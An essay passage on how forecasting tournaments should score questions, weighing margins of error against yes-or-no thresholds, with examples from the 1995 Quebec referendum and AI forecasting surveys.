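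Forecasters who say they were almost right are sometimes correct that the result was close, but a close result doesn't justify a confident forecast. In 1995 Quebec voted against independence by 50.6% to 49.4%. Someone who gave independence a 90% chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points in the vote share, must have expected it to get about 53.8% of the vote. The actual share was 4.4 points lower, or about 1.5 standard deviations. That is a smaller error than a Brier score of 0.81 suggests, but too large to call the forecast almost right.

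Organisers can deal with such excuses by giving credit for closeness only to forecasters who stated a distribution before the result, and by treating wins the same way. A forecaster who wants credit for losing by half a point must also accept a worse score for winning by half a point after expecting to win by ten. The checking date limits claims of being early in the same way.

Someone who chooses the measure after the outcome is known can usually find a flattering one. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to measure how close a forecast came, and each has an independent 30% chance of making it look good. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Cotra had such a choice when she reviewed her 2025 revenue forecast of $17 billion. She had misread the question as asking about revenue for the whole year, and that figure turned out to be very close to $17 billion, so she could have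 called her forecast nearly perfect. But she realised that she had calculated it by multiplying the survey's annualised starting figure, so the fair comparison was with $30.5 billion, and she said she had "completely bombed" the question.

The question itself should name the quantity, its source, its scale and the scoring rule. If the quantity has no good definition, it is better to have no margin than to invent one later.

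Thresholds can also be arbitrary, which is an argument for margins. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She defined this as the leading company losing less than 25% of its speed of progress if it fired all its technical staff, and called the 25% threshold "pretty arbitrary". Nobody will run that experiment, so asking how much speed the company would lose wouldn't produce a number to score. A question about something measurable, such as the size of the technical staff, would be easier to score but would measure something different.

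Some thresholds matter in themselves. When OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as "high", it activated safeguards that refuse certain requests and send others to experts for review. People whose work those safeguards affect needed to know whether the company would act, not how close it came to a different decision. The same is true of whether a law applies to a company. Questions like these should be scored yes-or-no. To identify them, an organiser should write down beforehand what will change if the answer is yes. If nothing changes sharply at the threshold, the question should ask for the quantity instead.

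Yes-or-no questions are also easier to answer, since forecasters need to give only one number. Most answers to the AI 2025 survey's numerical questions lacked a valid range. Yes-or-no questions can also be resolved with less precise data. Open Philanthropy found that even clearly worded old forecasts could be hard to check, such as one from 1967 about the number of Americans aged 14 or over in 2000. One of the two sources used to check it gave figures only for people aged 15 or over, and the sources disagreed substantially. Such a disagreement changes every margin, but it changes a yes-or-no result only if the outcome is near the threshold.

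A sensible compromise is to ask for a range only when an official source regularly publishes the number, and to keep the other questions as they are. Ranges would then cover benchmark scores, revenue and perhaps incident counts. Most questions about ratings and laws would still have a single probability and no margin, so only a calibration table over many of them could reveal overconfidence. Organisers should choose those questions before anyone knows the answers, publish how many they cancel, and spread them across companies and countries so that one election or one company's decision can't settle most of them.
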